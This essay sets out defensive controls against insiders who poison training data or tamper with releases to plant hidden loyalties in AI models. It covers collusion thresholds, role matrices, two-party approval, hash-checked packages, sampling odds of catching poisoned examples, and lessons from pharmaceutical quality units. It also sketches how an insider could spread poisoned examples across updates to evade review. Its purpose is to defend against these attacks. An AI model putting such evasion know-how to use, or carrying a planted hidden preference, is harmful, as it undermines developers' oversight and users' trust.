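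The ACFE data do not show that two-person rules fail about half the time. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud he or she had investigated. Larger frauds tend to involve more people, so the sample probably overstates how common collusion is. But it also contains only frauds that somebody discovered, and a well-organised group may be harder to catch. The share of cases involving collusion ranges from 33% in the United States and Canada to 65% or more in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia. It was 54% at technology companies, but the study includes only about 90 cases from them.

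The number of people who took part in a fraud can also differ from the number it required. Examiners blamed a third of the cases mainly on a lack of internal controls and another 19% on someone overriding the controls. Many of the people who acted alone probably did so because nothing required a second person, and some groups may have been larger than necessary. The survey also leaves out employees who considered stealing but gave up because they would have needed an accomplice. A researcher would have to know how often that happens to measure how well a two-person rule works.

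ACFE also asked who the accomplices were. Other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29% and customers 11%. An invoice fraud by one employee and one vendor has a collusion threshold of 1, because the vendor holds no permissions inside the company. But the staff of a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data should be counted along with the developer's own, because they are in effect selecting data.

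Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, so anyone who tries to recruit a colleague runs a real risk of being reported. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that rotated jobs or made people take holidays, compared with 12 months elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and organisations with such policies may be better run in other ways. Rotating approvers would make it harder to build a lasting partnership with one of them, but if the new approvers come from the data team, some of them will have worked on the datasets they are judging.

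Fraud may also be a poor guide to accomplices' motives. An accomplice to theft can expect a share of the money. Someone who wants a secretly loyal model can pay accomplices too, and a government can threaten them. But such a model could do much more harm than theft, so more approvers might refuse to help. The ACFE figures cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### When too few people can do the work

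Every increase in the threshold takes permissions away from someone, and eventually too few people can do the job. When the company took data approval away from D, B became the only person who could approve data. C was already the only one who could release the model, so the work now stops if either B or C falls ill, rather than only C.

Li, Tripunitara and Wang formalize this problem in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*. A resiliency policy requires that, if any *s* people are absent, the rest can still form *d* separate teams, each with all the necessary permissions among its members. *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (2016) uses the notation res(*P*, *s*, *d*, *t*), where *P* is the set of permissions and *t* is the maximum team size. The standard example is a natural disaster in which several teams must carry out the same operation in different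 places. An AI developer will usually need only one team, so *d* = 1.

Resiliency conflicts with separation of duties because releasing a sound model takes the same permissions as releasing a tampered one. If releasing a tampered model takes at least *k* people, so does releasing a sound one. A developer that sets *k* to 3 therefore cannot let two people handle an urgent release on their own, unless it sets up an emergency procedure, which could itself be used to release a tampered model.

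Hiring people as backups solves part of the problem. Suppose the company adds F, who can approve data, and G, who can release models. The team can now lose any one person, and the threshold is still 3. But the number of three-person groups that could carry out the attack rises from two to six. If the company hires only F, to save a salary, and gives F both backup permissions, the threshold falls to 2, because F and D then hold all five permissions between them.

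It is possible to work out how small a team can be if it needs a threshold of 3 and must also be able to lose any one member. Each of the five permissions then needs at least two holders. Four people are not enough. For the threshold to be 3, every pair of people must lack some permission, which the other two must both hold. Four people form six pairs, and each pair would need a different missing permission, but there are only five. Five people are enough if each holds two permissions:

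- The first edits data and launches runs.
- The second launches runs and approves data.
- The third approves data and signs evaluations.
- The fourth signs evaluations and releases models.
- The fifth releases models and edits data.

Any two of the five people hold at most four of the five permissions, and every permission has two holders. No one can both edit and approve data, or both launch runs and sign evaluations. The arrangement assumes that all five people are competent at both of their jobs, which may not be the case in a small research group.

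Absences are harder to handle when they happen in the middle of a task. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes resiliency as a game in which one player tries to assign people to a task and the other removes them. In the simplest version, all the removals happen at the start. In a harder version, more people drop out as the work goes on, which is closer to a training project that lasts for weeks. Dynamic separation makes replacements harder to find because it also rules people out. If the approver resigns halfway through, a colleague who helped edit the dataset cannot take over.

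A rule can also be so strict that nobody can do the work even with everyone present. Suppose only two researchers can read the language of a new fine-tuning dataset, and each wrote part of it. If people may not approve datasets they worked on, no qualified person can approve this one. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) addresses the general question of whether any valid assignment exists. Given a list of the permissions each person could have and a set of constraints, an assignment is valid if it stays within the list, gives every resource at least one authorised person and satisfies all the constraints. This problem is also hard in general, but it becomes manageable when there are few resources and the constraints are of common kinds, partly because people with identical entries in the list are interchangeable.

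Being told that no valid assignment exists is not much help to a team with a deadline. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2021), in *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, therefore look for the least bad assignment. Each assignment *A* has a cost:

*w*(*A*) = Ω(*A*) + *w*ₓ(*A*)

Here Ω(*A*) is the penalty for giving people permissions outside the original list, and *w*ₓ(*A*) is the penalty for the constraints that the assignment breaks. An assignment that adds no permissions and breaks no constraints has a penalty of zero. For the dataset that only two researchers can read, the company might set a penalty of 10 for letting one author approve everything, 6 for using an approver who cannot read the language, and 3 for having each author approve the other's part. The third option has the lowest penalty. The two authors could still poison the data by approving each other's examples, but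 neither could do it alone. The penalties are the company's own judgements, and a manager who badly wants the release could set a low one for any option, so someone outside the project should set them in advance.

### One number as a design target

A threshold is easier to check than a general claim to separate duties, which a company can make truthfully under a very lax rule. Anyone with the list of permissions and paths can recalculate the threshold and see whether a reorganisation or a new hire has lowered it. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) notes that requiring at least *k* people sets a high-level rule for a task without referring to its individual steps. A developer can therefore keep the same target when it changes how it trains models, although someone has to draw up the paths again.

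But a higher threshold does not always mean a lower risk. Take the company with 200 proposers and 20 approvers, and add 20 people who release models, so that an attack needs one person from each group. With the same 0.1% chance that any one person is dishonest, the chance that all three groups contain a dishonest person is about 0.007%. A small company with five proposers, two approvers and no separate releasers has a threshold of 2, yet the chance that both groups contain a dishonest person is about 0.001%, seven times lower, because the groups are so much smaller. Reducing the number of people who hold a permission can therefore lower the risk more than adding another approval step.

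The threshold counts everyone whose permissions an attacker needs, including people who may help without knowing it. If B approves datasets without reading them, D needs only C's cooperation, even though the threshold is 3. If C also signs without checking, D can carry out the attack alone. The threshold is therefore easy to inflate by adding approvers who don't check what they sign.

A developer also cannot be sure that its list of paths is complete. A missed path can make the true threshold lower than the calculated one, but not higher. Because the threshold depends only on the weakest path, a company with ten equally weak paths does not raise it until it has fixed all ten.

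These objections are reasons not to maximize the number, but a developer can still set a minimum for it. It could require a threshold of at least 2 on every known path, counting administrators, contractors and AI agents, before it adds a third person to any of them. It should also record how many groups of the smallest size could carry out an attack and whether any of their members report to each other. A team where two groups of three could carry out an attack is better protected than one where six could, even though both have a threshold of 3.

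Regulators and outside auditors could ask a developer for the size of the smallest group of employees who could change a model's goals and release it without anyone else's approval. The developer can answer without naming anyone or describing its systems. If the answer is one, the developer may be reluctant to publish it, since an intelligence service would then know that it needs to recruit only one person, but the developer could still tell an auditor in confidence.

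## Assigning roles from data selection to release

A developer that wants a collusion threshold of 3 still has to decide who gets which permission. The arrangement below uses seven roles, each a set of permissions that several people can hold. The proposer assembles the data for a training run and plans the run. The data approver reads the data and accepts or rejects it. The run launcher, typically an infrastructure engineer, starts and restarts training. The evaluator runs the tests that count towards release, and the release authority decides whether the model goes into use. The access administrator controls who holds which permission, and the log keeper looks after the records.

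### The role matrix

In the table, "does" means that the role carries out the action, and "approves" means that the action has no effect until someone in that role agrees. "Tests" means that the action also needs that role's signed test results. A dash means no permission. The rows follow the earlier list of actions, except that dataset approval and release approval appear as cells instead of rows, and the model specification and the reward have separate rows because they need different approvers.

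| Action | Proposer | Data approver | Run launcher | Evaluator | Release authority | Access administrator | Log keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and editing data | does | approves | – | – | – | – | – |
| Writing the data filters | – | approves | does | – | – | – | – |
| Writing the reward | does | approves | – | – | – | – | – |
| Writing the model specification | does | – | – | – | approves | – | – |
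| Setting the run configuration | does | approves | – | – | – | – | – |
| Launching and restarting runs | – | – | does | – | – | – | – |
| Replacing a checkpoint | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluating the model | – | – | – | does | – | – | – |
| Releasing a model | does | – | – | tests | approves | – | – |
| Changing the system prompt | does | – | – | tests | approves | – | – |
| Granting access | – | – | – | – | approves | does, in pairs | – |
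| Administering logs | – | – | – | – | – | – | does |

The proposer has the most cells because a researcher needs to design a whole experiment, but nothing she does takes effect until someone else approves it. The data approver signs the dataset, the reward and the run configuration as one package, since any one of them can undermine a careful review of the other two. For example, an approver might overlook 50 unusual examples among 24,500. If the configuration then repeated each of those 50 a hundred times, they would make up 17% of what the model trains on.

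The release authority approves the model specification because the evaluators test the model against it. If the proposer and the data approver could set the specification by themselves, they could define a hidden preference as intended behaviour.

Run launchers write the data filters because proposers must be kept away from them, as explained earlier, and a data approver would be testing her own filter. Launchers cannot edit data, so a launcher who left a gap in a filter would still need a proposer to exploit it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a second person approve every filter update, and here the data approver does this.

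Launching a training run needs no separate approval. The training system checks that the run has already been approved, so a second engineer would have nothing new to review. Nobody may replace a checkpoint. The training system writes each one once, and correcting a model requires a new run that produces a new checkpoint. If storage fails and damages a file, an engineer can restore it with temporary access, and the restored file must match its original checksum.

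The evaluator reports results, and a separate release authority, which does none of the work it judges, decides whether to release the model. Its ability to refuse in practice depends on its independence from the managers who want the model released. The access administrator and the log keeper have only one permission each, because either could use a second one and then hide that use.

Suppose there are two administrators, every other role has one holder, and nobody holds two roles. Poisoning the fine-tuning data then takes five people, and changing the system prompt takes three. The threshold cannot exceed the number of people needed to grant access, so the table requires both administrators and the release authority for each grant. The threshold is therefore 3.

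The figure of five for poisoned data overstates the protection, however, because the launcher, the evaluator and the release authority can all take part without knowing the data is poisoned. The proposer only needs the data approver to agree, or to miss the poisoned examples, so most of the protection depends on how well that one person reviews the data.

### How two-party control works

The catalogue of security controls for information systems from NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorization, another name for two-party control. NIST leaves each organisation to list the commands that need it. A developer using the matrix would start the list with every action that has an "approves" cell.

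An employee in a hurry can ignore a rule that exists only in a policy document. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the NIST control for frontier AI developers and calls for technical enforcement, either by an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic secret.

In an approval workflow, a program has the permission instead of any employee, and it acts only on valid requests from two different people. This suits datasets and releases. But whoever administers the program can switch the check off, so the developer should count that person as an access administrator.

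Splitting a secret suits actions that need a key, such as signing a release. Let the key be a number *k*. A program picks a random number *m*, gives the holder numbered *i* the value

*y*ᵢ = *k* + *m* · *i*

and then deletes *k* and *m*. Each holder now has one point on a straight line whose height at zero is the key. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder cannot work out *k*. Two points fix the line: holders 1 and 2, for example, can compute *k* = 2*y*₁ − *y*₂. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of *y*ᵢ gives no hint either.) With five holders, any two can sign and the other three can be on holiday. No administrator can waive the rule, but the machine that puts the key back together briefly holds all of it and needs protecting accordingly.

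The SL5 draft, dated March 2026, describes security meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Its version of the two-party rule emphasizes the weights of the most capable models and the keys that protect them. For any operation on those weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the highest of five personnel tiers. Thiergart and colleagues argue that two-party control matters particularly because private companies cannot vet staff thoroughly enough to stop a sophisticated adversary.

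The draft does less to protect training data. It calls for human review of data that automated detectors have quarantined. Examples that the company's own staff write and that no detector flags could reach training unread, unless the company adds datasets to its list of actions that need two people. The draft is a first version and covers only measures that take years to prepare, so this may change, but a developer worried about secret loyalties should add datasets to the list now.

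Software developers have more detailed rules. SLSA's *Source* is part of a standard for securing the software supply chain. At its highest level, it requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch, which is a line of development such as the one a company releases from. If an untrusted person wrote the change, two trusted people have to review it. An AI developer could apply the same rule to fine-tuning examples from contractors by having two data approvers read them.

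Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and said the company was implementing it. It also called producing and deploying a model almost identical to building and deploying software, a comparison that, like the Clark and Wilson certification rule, fits code better than data. The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributions, but cautions that this does not imply endorsement. Neither document shows how strictly any developer enforces two-party control today.

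### One update from proposal to release

Suppose a company's assistant refuses too many harmless questions about medicines, and a researcher wants to correct this with more fine-tuning. Her dataset has 23,000 examples that the company approved for an earlier model and 1,500 new ones.

She submits the new examples with a plan that states the purpose, the source of each file, the starting checkpoint and the expected change in behaviour. If an AI model wrote some of the examples, the plan must name the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider this critical because a model can pass on hidden traits through data that looks harmless, especially to a model built from the same base. The system rejects any file without a source and any starting checkpoint without a complete record. Material from outside the company waits in a separate staging area for automated screening, as the SL5 draft requires. The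 data filter runs last so nobody can add examples after it.

The system then copies everything into write-once storage and computes a hash, which is the same kind of fingerprint as a checksum. The hash covers the whole package:

*h* = H( H(data) ‖ H(reward) ‖ H(configuration) ‖ H(starting checkpoint) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins hashes end to end. Changing one character of the data changes *h*. From this point the system rejects all edits. If the researcher finds a mistake, she has to submit a new package, which gets a new hash and has no approvals. SLSA has the same rule for software, where a change made during a review needs review too.

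Only then does the system draw a data approver at random from the qualified people who did not work on the package. It refuses approvals from the researcher, anyone named in the data's records, and anyone whose access has expired. The approval applies only to *h* and to one purpose, so a dataset approved for a research experiment needs a new approval before it is used for a model that customers will use. SLSA similarly ties approvals to a context, so moving reviewed code from one place to another requires a new review.

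To start training, the launcher gives the system *h*. The system hashes the files it is about to load and refuses to start unless the result equals the approved hash. It refuses extra settings typed in at launch, and it repeats the check at every restart because someone could otherwise change the data after a crash. It runs only signed training code. Thiergart and colleagues require testing and signing for all code with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and prohibit interactive coding there.

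Researchers could not work if every trial run went through these steps. SLSA lets an organisation protect its main and release branches and leave experimental ones open. A developer can similarly let researchers launch experiments freely if the system blocks experimental checkpoints from being released or used as the starting point for a release. Data generated by an experimental model should go through approval like any other data.

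When the approved run ends, the system stores the final checkpoint with a hash of its weights. The evaluators, who took no part in building the dataset or running the training, use that hash to fetch the checkpoint. They check that the model now answers harmless questions about medicines and still refuses harmful ones, because a project to reduce refusals could hide an attempt to make the model too compliant. The system rejects results for any other hash or from anyone who worked on the model. It logs each test at the start, so nobody can repeat the tests and submit only the best result.

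The release authority receives the plan, the approval and all the results, including failures. The system blocks the release if a signature is missing, if one person signed in two roles, or if the evaluators tested different weights or a different system prompt. The servers then load only weights with the approved hash and recompute the hash at intervals. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run this check through hardware, which would make it harder for someone who controls the server software to fake the result. They also want the log to record who approved the release, what tests took place and how the company intended the model to behave.

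The check before training ensures that the run starts from the package the approver signed, and the check after training ensures that the released weights are the ones the evaluators tested. Checks during training are weaker because there is no fixed hash to compare with. None of these checks shows that the package was harmless.

### What the approver reads

An approver who reads only a summary of the data depends on whoever wrote it, usually the proposer or one of the proposer's tools. The approver should therefore read the data itself, but doesn't need to read all of it every time. SLSA requires a system to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would do, which for text means a comparison of the old version with the new one. A data approver can use the same kind of comparison and concentrate on the 1,500 new examples.

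An approver who reads 100 random examples out of 24,500 has about a 31% chance of seeing at least one of 90 poisoned ones. If all 90 are among the 1,500 new examples and she reads 100 random examples from those, her chance is 99.8%. Reading all 1,500 at a minute each would take 25 hours, which is reasonable for an update that many people will use.

A patient insider could spread the 90 examples over ten updates, with nine in each. If every update has 1,500 new examples and its approver reads 100 of them, the approver has about a 46% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The chance that all ten updates pass without an approver seeing one is about 0.2%. But if an approver first finds one in the ninth update, the company has already trained on most of the poison, so it needs records that show what else the same person contributed.

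These figures again depend on the approver recognising a poisoned example when she sees one, and she may miss even clumsy poison in a subject she doesn't know. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* reproduces a separate NIST control for changes to systems. Under that control, both people should have the skills to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for the result. For the medicines dataset, this means at least one approver should know something about medicines.

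### Who may approve, and who chooses

Proposers, data approvers and evaluators can follow a dynamic rule, under which one person may hold all three roles but act in only one for a given model. The access administrator, log keeper and release authority should have permanent roles, because their power extends to every model. The run launcher should at least never be a proposer, because she writes the filters.

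A dynamic rule works only if the system can identify who is acting. If two researchers share a login, the system cannot determine which of them edited the data and may let that same person approve it. NIST advises organisations to consider the loss of accountability before they permit shared accounts. Someone with a second account could also approve her own dataset. The developer should therefore give each person only one account for these actions and prohibit shared accounts.

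NIST also advises organisations to consider rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion, and the SL5 draft repeats that advice unchanged. A published rota would be a poor way to do this, because if 20 approvers take turns by the week, a proposer with one accomplice among them knows when to submit. Drawing approvers at random from a pool avoids this problem, and the developer can rotate the pool's membership every few months. The proposer and her manager should have no influence over the draw, though they can tell the system which skills the dataset requires.

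A proposer may have a good reason to object to an approver, such as a dispute between them. The system can allow one objection per package, with a written reason that the log keeper sees. Unlimited objections would in effect let the proposer choose her own approver.

### Access that expires

The matrix determines who may take an action, but those people do not need the permission all the time. *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which no one has persistent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker to grant it for a limited time and gives a business reason.

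Suppose 30 proposers can edit datasets and each needs to do so for about four hours a week. With standing access, they hold that permission for 30 × 8,760, or about 263,000, person-hours a year. With temporary access, they hold it for about 6,200, or 2.4% of that. An intruder who steals a proposer's password at a random moment will then usually have no edit access and will have to request it from a colleague, who may wonder why.

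Temporary access protects less against the proposer herself, because she has a genuine reason to edit datasets and her colleague will approve her requests. The main benefit is a record of when she had access and what reason she gave. If someone later finds poisoned examples, the log keeper can check whether that reason matches the files she changed.

The developer should distinguish between giving someone a role and activating it. Giving a role requires two administrators and the release authority. This is slow, but it happens only when somebody joins or changes jobs. Activating a role for an afternoon requires one colleague and should take a minute. If it takes an hour, people will ask for the longest period available and keep the role active, which brings back standing access.

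NIST recommends that the system remove temporary accounts automatically after a set period, rather than leaving the timing to an administrator. It also asks organisations to review privileges regularly and remove any that are no longer needed. A researcher who changed teams two years ago but can still activate the proposer role counts towards the threshold just like a current proposer.

### Emergency access

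Two-party control causes delays when only one authorised person is available. NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response. Its catalogue provides for emergency accounts, which staff can activate quickly without the normal approval. The system should disable or remove these accounts after a fixed time. The catalogue also lists them among the account types that an organisation may wish to prohibit.

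A developer can avoid most of the conflict by letting one person on call switch off a deployed model or restore the previous version. These are the urgent steps if the model starts giving dangerous advice. Neither puts a new model into use, so this permission doesn't make it easier to release a tampered one. The person on call could misuse it to interrupt the service, which is costly but easy to notice and reverse. Because the company may have withdrawn an old version for a hidden fault, the system should offer only versions that the release authority still considers sound.

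Changing the system prompt is the harder case because it is often the quickest way to stop a particular bad behaviour and also one of the easiest ways to tamper with the model's behaviour. The developer could prepare a few restrictive prompts in advance, have the evaluators test them, and let the person on call choose among them. A newly written prompt would still need a proposer, an evaluator and the release authority, even at night.

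Some emergencies need broad access, such as a storage failure that threatens months of training. Two engineers should then open the emergency account together. The system should record the session, close it after a few hours and alert the log keeper immediately. Afterwards, the system should recompute the hash of every dataset and checkpoint the engineers could have changed, and withdraw approval from any that no longer match.

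Someone who neither used nor approved the emergency access should review each session within a few days. The reviewer should compare what the engineers did with the reason they gave, ask whether ordinary temporary access would have been enough, and count the sessions. If a team opens the emergency account every week, it has become a normal procedure, and the threshold for the whole company is then the number of people needed to open it.

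### Permissions and logs in different hands

NIST's description of separation of duties includes a rule that staff who administer access do not also administer audit records. Under this rule, an administrator who misuses her power to grant permissions cannot delete the entries that show it.

The log keeper needs limits too, because she could delete entries for an accomplice. An older NIST control, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two people to approve moving or deleting any audit records the organisation specifies. A developer can also keep the log in write-once storage, so that even two log keepers cannot delete an entry before a fixed date.

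A company sometimes has to delete part of a dataset, for example when a person demands the removal of their private data. SLSA allows organisations to expunge material from a project's history only for legal or privacy reasons. It recommends that this require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and that the organisation log the removal. Deleting training data also changes the dataset's hash, so the package behind an existing model no longer matches its approval. The log should therefore keep the old hash, the new hash and the reason for the deletion. Otherwise, an insider could use a privacy request to destroy the evidence of what she added.

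The matrix also needs to cover automated tools. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that copies code between projects, from two-party review, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A program that adds new examples to a dataset every night should meet the same condition. If one engineer can change it without review, she can use it to put data into training without the data approver's consent.

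### When the team is too small

Seven roles with backups may be more than a small company can staff. *Frontier Model Security* argues that even young AI companies without large resources can implement two-party control, but it does not explain how. A small company can use the earlier test for incompatible actions to decide which roles to combine. For the same model, one person should never both edit and approve data, approve data and evaluate the model, or evaluate the model and approve its release. Other combinations carry less risk.

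Three people can satisfy this. The first proposes the update and launches it, which is tolerable because the system accepts only the approved hash. The second approves the data and later the release, and the third evaluates the model. All three have to take part in any release, so the threshold for poisoned data is 3. Nobody on the team should write the filters, grant access or keep the logs. The company's security staff or an outside provider can do those jobs for several teams.

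Under dynamic separation, the three people can also swap roles between updates. The threshold formula then gives 1, because it counts the permissions people hold and each person holds all of them. The system still requires three different people for each update, but this protection depends on its records of who did what, so a small team needs an independent log keeper more than a large one does.

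Rotating roles has another drawback. After three updates, all three team members have edited some of the model's training data, so a strict rule would bar them all from approving the fourth. The team can apply the rule only to the new data in each update, but then it relies on earlier reviewers to have caught any poisoned data in previous updates. Alternatively, it can choose one person who never edits data for that model. That keeps the approver independent, but gives a dishonest colleague months to win her over.

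Another option is to borrow an approver from a different team. She has less stake in the release date but will probably know less about the data, so the proposer should give her a written explanation of each group of examples. She also needs time to check the explanation against the examples, because an approver with only an hour between her own deadlines will tend to approve whatever she receives. A company with only one team could hire an outside reviewer, but that reviewer would see confidential training data and count as an insider.

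If nobody suitable is available, the team can wait. A two-week delay to an update about medicine questions harms users a little, and the old model stays in service. Waiting is hard to accept when a competitor has just released something better or a large customer is expecting the new model. The company should therefore decide in advance which updates can wait and for how long, and give someone outside the team the authority to grant exceptions.

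## An independent unit that can refuse release: the example of drug manufacturing

The role matrix lets the release authority refuse a model, but whether she can do so when her managers want the launch depends on how much power and protection the company gives her. Drug manufacturers have faced this pressure for decades, because a finished batch earns money only once somebody approves it. The law therefore requires them to have a quality unit, a department that can reject any batch. This requirement is part of good manufacturing practice, which Anthropic named among its precedents for two-party control.

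### What the law gives the unit

Section 211.22 of the US rules for finished medicines, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978), requires a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject all ingredients, containers, labels, part-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit must have access to adequate laboratories and put its responsibilities in writing. If another company makes the drug under contract, the unit still decides whether to accept it.

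The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. If it lacked that power, a production manager could loosen the test limits until a bad batch passed. In the role matrix, the release authority approves the model specification for the same reason.

Under section 211.192, eCFR's *Production record review*, the unit must review and approve all production and control records for a batch before its release. If the unit finds an unexplained discrepancy, or the batch fails a specification, the company must investigate thoroughly, even if it has already shipped the batch. The investigation must extend to other batches and other drugs that the same fault may have affected.

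Section 211.22 does not require the unit to be independent of production or specify whom it reports to. ICH Q7, an international guideline for active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect, explicitly calls for a quality unit independent of production. The US regulator, the FDA, adopted it as non-binding guidance in *Q7A Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2001). The guidance lists 15 responsibilities that the quality unit should not delegate, such as releasing or rejecting every active ingredient, approving changes that could affect quality, and making sure that someone investigates critical deviations. Production has its own list, which includes following pre-approved instructions and reporting deviations.

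Independence has a narrow meaning here. According to the questions and answers in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015), the person who makes the final decision on a batch should have no responsibility for production. Other departments may take samples, run tests and even release raw materials, as long as the quality unit sets up and oversees the system for releasing them. This is looser than the role matrix, which keeps the deciding tests away from anyone who worked on the model. Drug makers can be looser partly because they must keep a reserve sample of each batch, at least twice the amount that most of the required tests use up, so someone else can repeat a suspicious test later.

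### A person who signs for every batch

European law also requires a named individual, called a Qualified Person. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires applicants for a licence to manufacture medicines to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. This person normally needs a university degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* adds that the national authority must register or approve each one.

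No batch may go on sale in the European Union until a Qualified Person has certified it. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), she must personally make sure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that she has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records her decision. The company keeps the register available to inspectors for at least five years. She may delegate 21 other tasks, such as checking that the records are complete and the investigations finished, but she needs continuing assurance that she can rely on the people and systems doing them. The trade article *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* describes her central responsibility as withholding certification until she has that assurance.

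The law makes it easier for her to refuse in several ways. The manufacturer must give her what she needs to do her job. If it replaces her unexpectedly, it must inform the authority immediately, so a company that dismisses someone for rejecting a batch can expect the authority to ask why. Member states must enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend her as soon as proceedings against her begin. In the United Kingdom, the licensing authority may refer to the *QP Code of Practice* (2015) in disciplinary cases. A Qualified Person can therefore tell a manager who presses her to sign that doing so could end her career.

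The manufacturer still pays the Qualified Person and everyone in the quality unit, sets their budgets and decides on their promotions, which weakens their independence. In a small organisation, the FDA guidance allows the unit to be a single person. The Directive even lets the licence holder act as the Qualified Person if he has the qualifications, so the owner of a small firm may certify his own product. A Qualified Person also cannot watch every step, so she depends on records that production staff wrote.

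### One batch from delivery to decision

Suppose a company is making a batch of blood-pressure tablets under the US rules. When the active ingredient arrives, staff check the labels and seals, give the lot its own code and put it in quarantine. They sample it according to statistical criteria and the supplier's past record. The company must itself run at least one test to confirm what the substance is. It may rely on the supplier's report for purity and strength if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. The quality unit then releases the lot for use or rejects it.

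Production staff follow a batch record copied from a master record, which one person prepared and a second person independently checked. The master record lists the ingredients, weights, instructions and expected yield. When a worker weighs out an ingredient, a second person confirms that the quality unit released it and that the weight and label are right. One person then adds the ingredient to the mixture and another verifies the addition. Automated equipment can replace one of the two people. The batch record names who carried out and who checked each significant step.

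During production, the quality unit approves or rejects the part-finished material, for example after tests of tablet weight. After each phase, staff compare the actual yield with the theoretical yield. A yield above the permitted maximum triggers an investigation, as does one below the minimum. Extra material may mean that someone added something without recording it.

Now suppose the mixer stops for 40 minutes, which the written procedure does not allow for, so the staff record and justify the deviation. Then the laboratory finds that the finished tablets dissolve too slowly. The company must investigate this out-of-specification result, which might come from a laboratory error, such as a badly calibrated instrument. The laboratory must keep complete data from all its tests, so nobody can discard the failed result and report only a later pass.

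If the tablets really do dissolve too slowly, the company must reject the batch. It may reprocess the tablets under a written procedure if the quality unit approves, but they must then meet the same standards as any other batch. Meanwhile, the investigators look at other batches made from the same ingredient lot or in the same mixer. Inventory records link each lot to the batches that used it, and distribution records let the company trace each batch for a recall.

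The mixer stoppage alone would not necessarily have prevented certification. Annex 16 allows a Qualified Person to consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation if the batch meets its registered specifications, the company has investigated thoroughly, and the assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. This lets her use judgement about how the company made the tablets, but not about whether they meet their specifications.

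### The same steps for a model

Most of these steps have a counterpart in training.

| Step for a drug batch | Counterpart for a model | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lot in quarantine | Dataset in a staging area until someone approves it | A file with no known source |
| Master record and the batch's copy of it | Approved run configuration and the settings the run loads | Any difference between them |
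| Batch record with names for each step | Training record of every launch, restart and checkpoint, with names | A checkpoint that no recorded run produced |
| Laboratory tests against the specification | Evaluation against the model specification | A missed limit that the company set before the run |
| Deviation report and investigation | Report on any change or anomaly during training | A cause that nobody can explain |
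| Certification or rejection | Release decision for one set of weights | Any of the above, if unresolved |

The approval steps described earlier cover much of this, but drug practice adds more in the middle of the process, where training controls are weakest. A long pretraining run rarely goes exactly as planned, and engineers may change a setting at night to stop it from failing. Requiring full approval for each change could waste a lot of computing time. Instead, the engineer could record the change and the reason immediately, and the run could continue while a reviewer who doesn't work on it assesses the change. The resulting checkpoint would stay in quarantine until the reviewer finished.

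A developer can use the yield check too. If an approved dataset has 24,500 examples and the plan is to train on each one three times, the run should read 73,500 examples. If the log shows 78,000, someone has to account for the extra 4,500. This check would catch an extra file added after approval, but not poisoned examples inside the approved dataset.

The duty to extend an investigation matters more for models than for tablets. If reviewers find planted examples in a dataset, they need to check every model trained on it, every model descended from those, and any dataset these models helped to write. A manufacturer keeps a batch's reserve sample until a year after the expiry date. The equivalent for a developer would be to keep each dataset and checkpoint for as long as any model descended from it remains in use.

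Putting all the checkers in one department keeps them independent of the researchers, but they lose the independence from each other that they have in the role matrix. Suppose the data approver, the evaluator and the release authority all report to a head of quality. If we count her as holding their permissions, tampering with the system prompt takes two people (the proposer and the head of quality) instead of three, and poisoning the fine-tuning data takes three instead of five. A developer that wants a quality unit should therefore have the release authority report to someone else, preferably on the board.

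### How quality units fail

Some quality units never receive the authority that the law requires. FDAnews, a trade publisher, reproduced an inspection finding about a firm whose written procedures did not give the quality unit authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had approved the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and then released the batch without a decision from the unit. An AI developer's release policy could fail in the same way if it required a safety review but allowed release without the reviewers' approval.

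The FDA regularly cites failures of the quality unit in warning letters, which it sends to firms after serious violations. It often asks the firm for a plan to give the unit enough authority and resources. These requests suggest that the unit often fails because it lacks the staff or authority within the company to enforce the rules, even if it knows them.

The dishonesty at Ranbaxy was larger. In May 2013 the US Department of Justice announced that Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of an Indian maker of generic drugs, had pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two plants in India and false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. It admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps, when some had been done weeks or months later than reported.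 It also admitted that it knew by the summer of 2007 that batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were out of specification, but did not notify the FDA until October.

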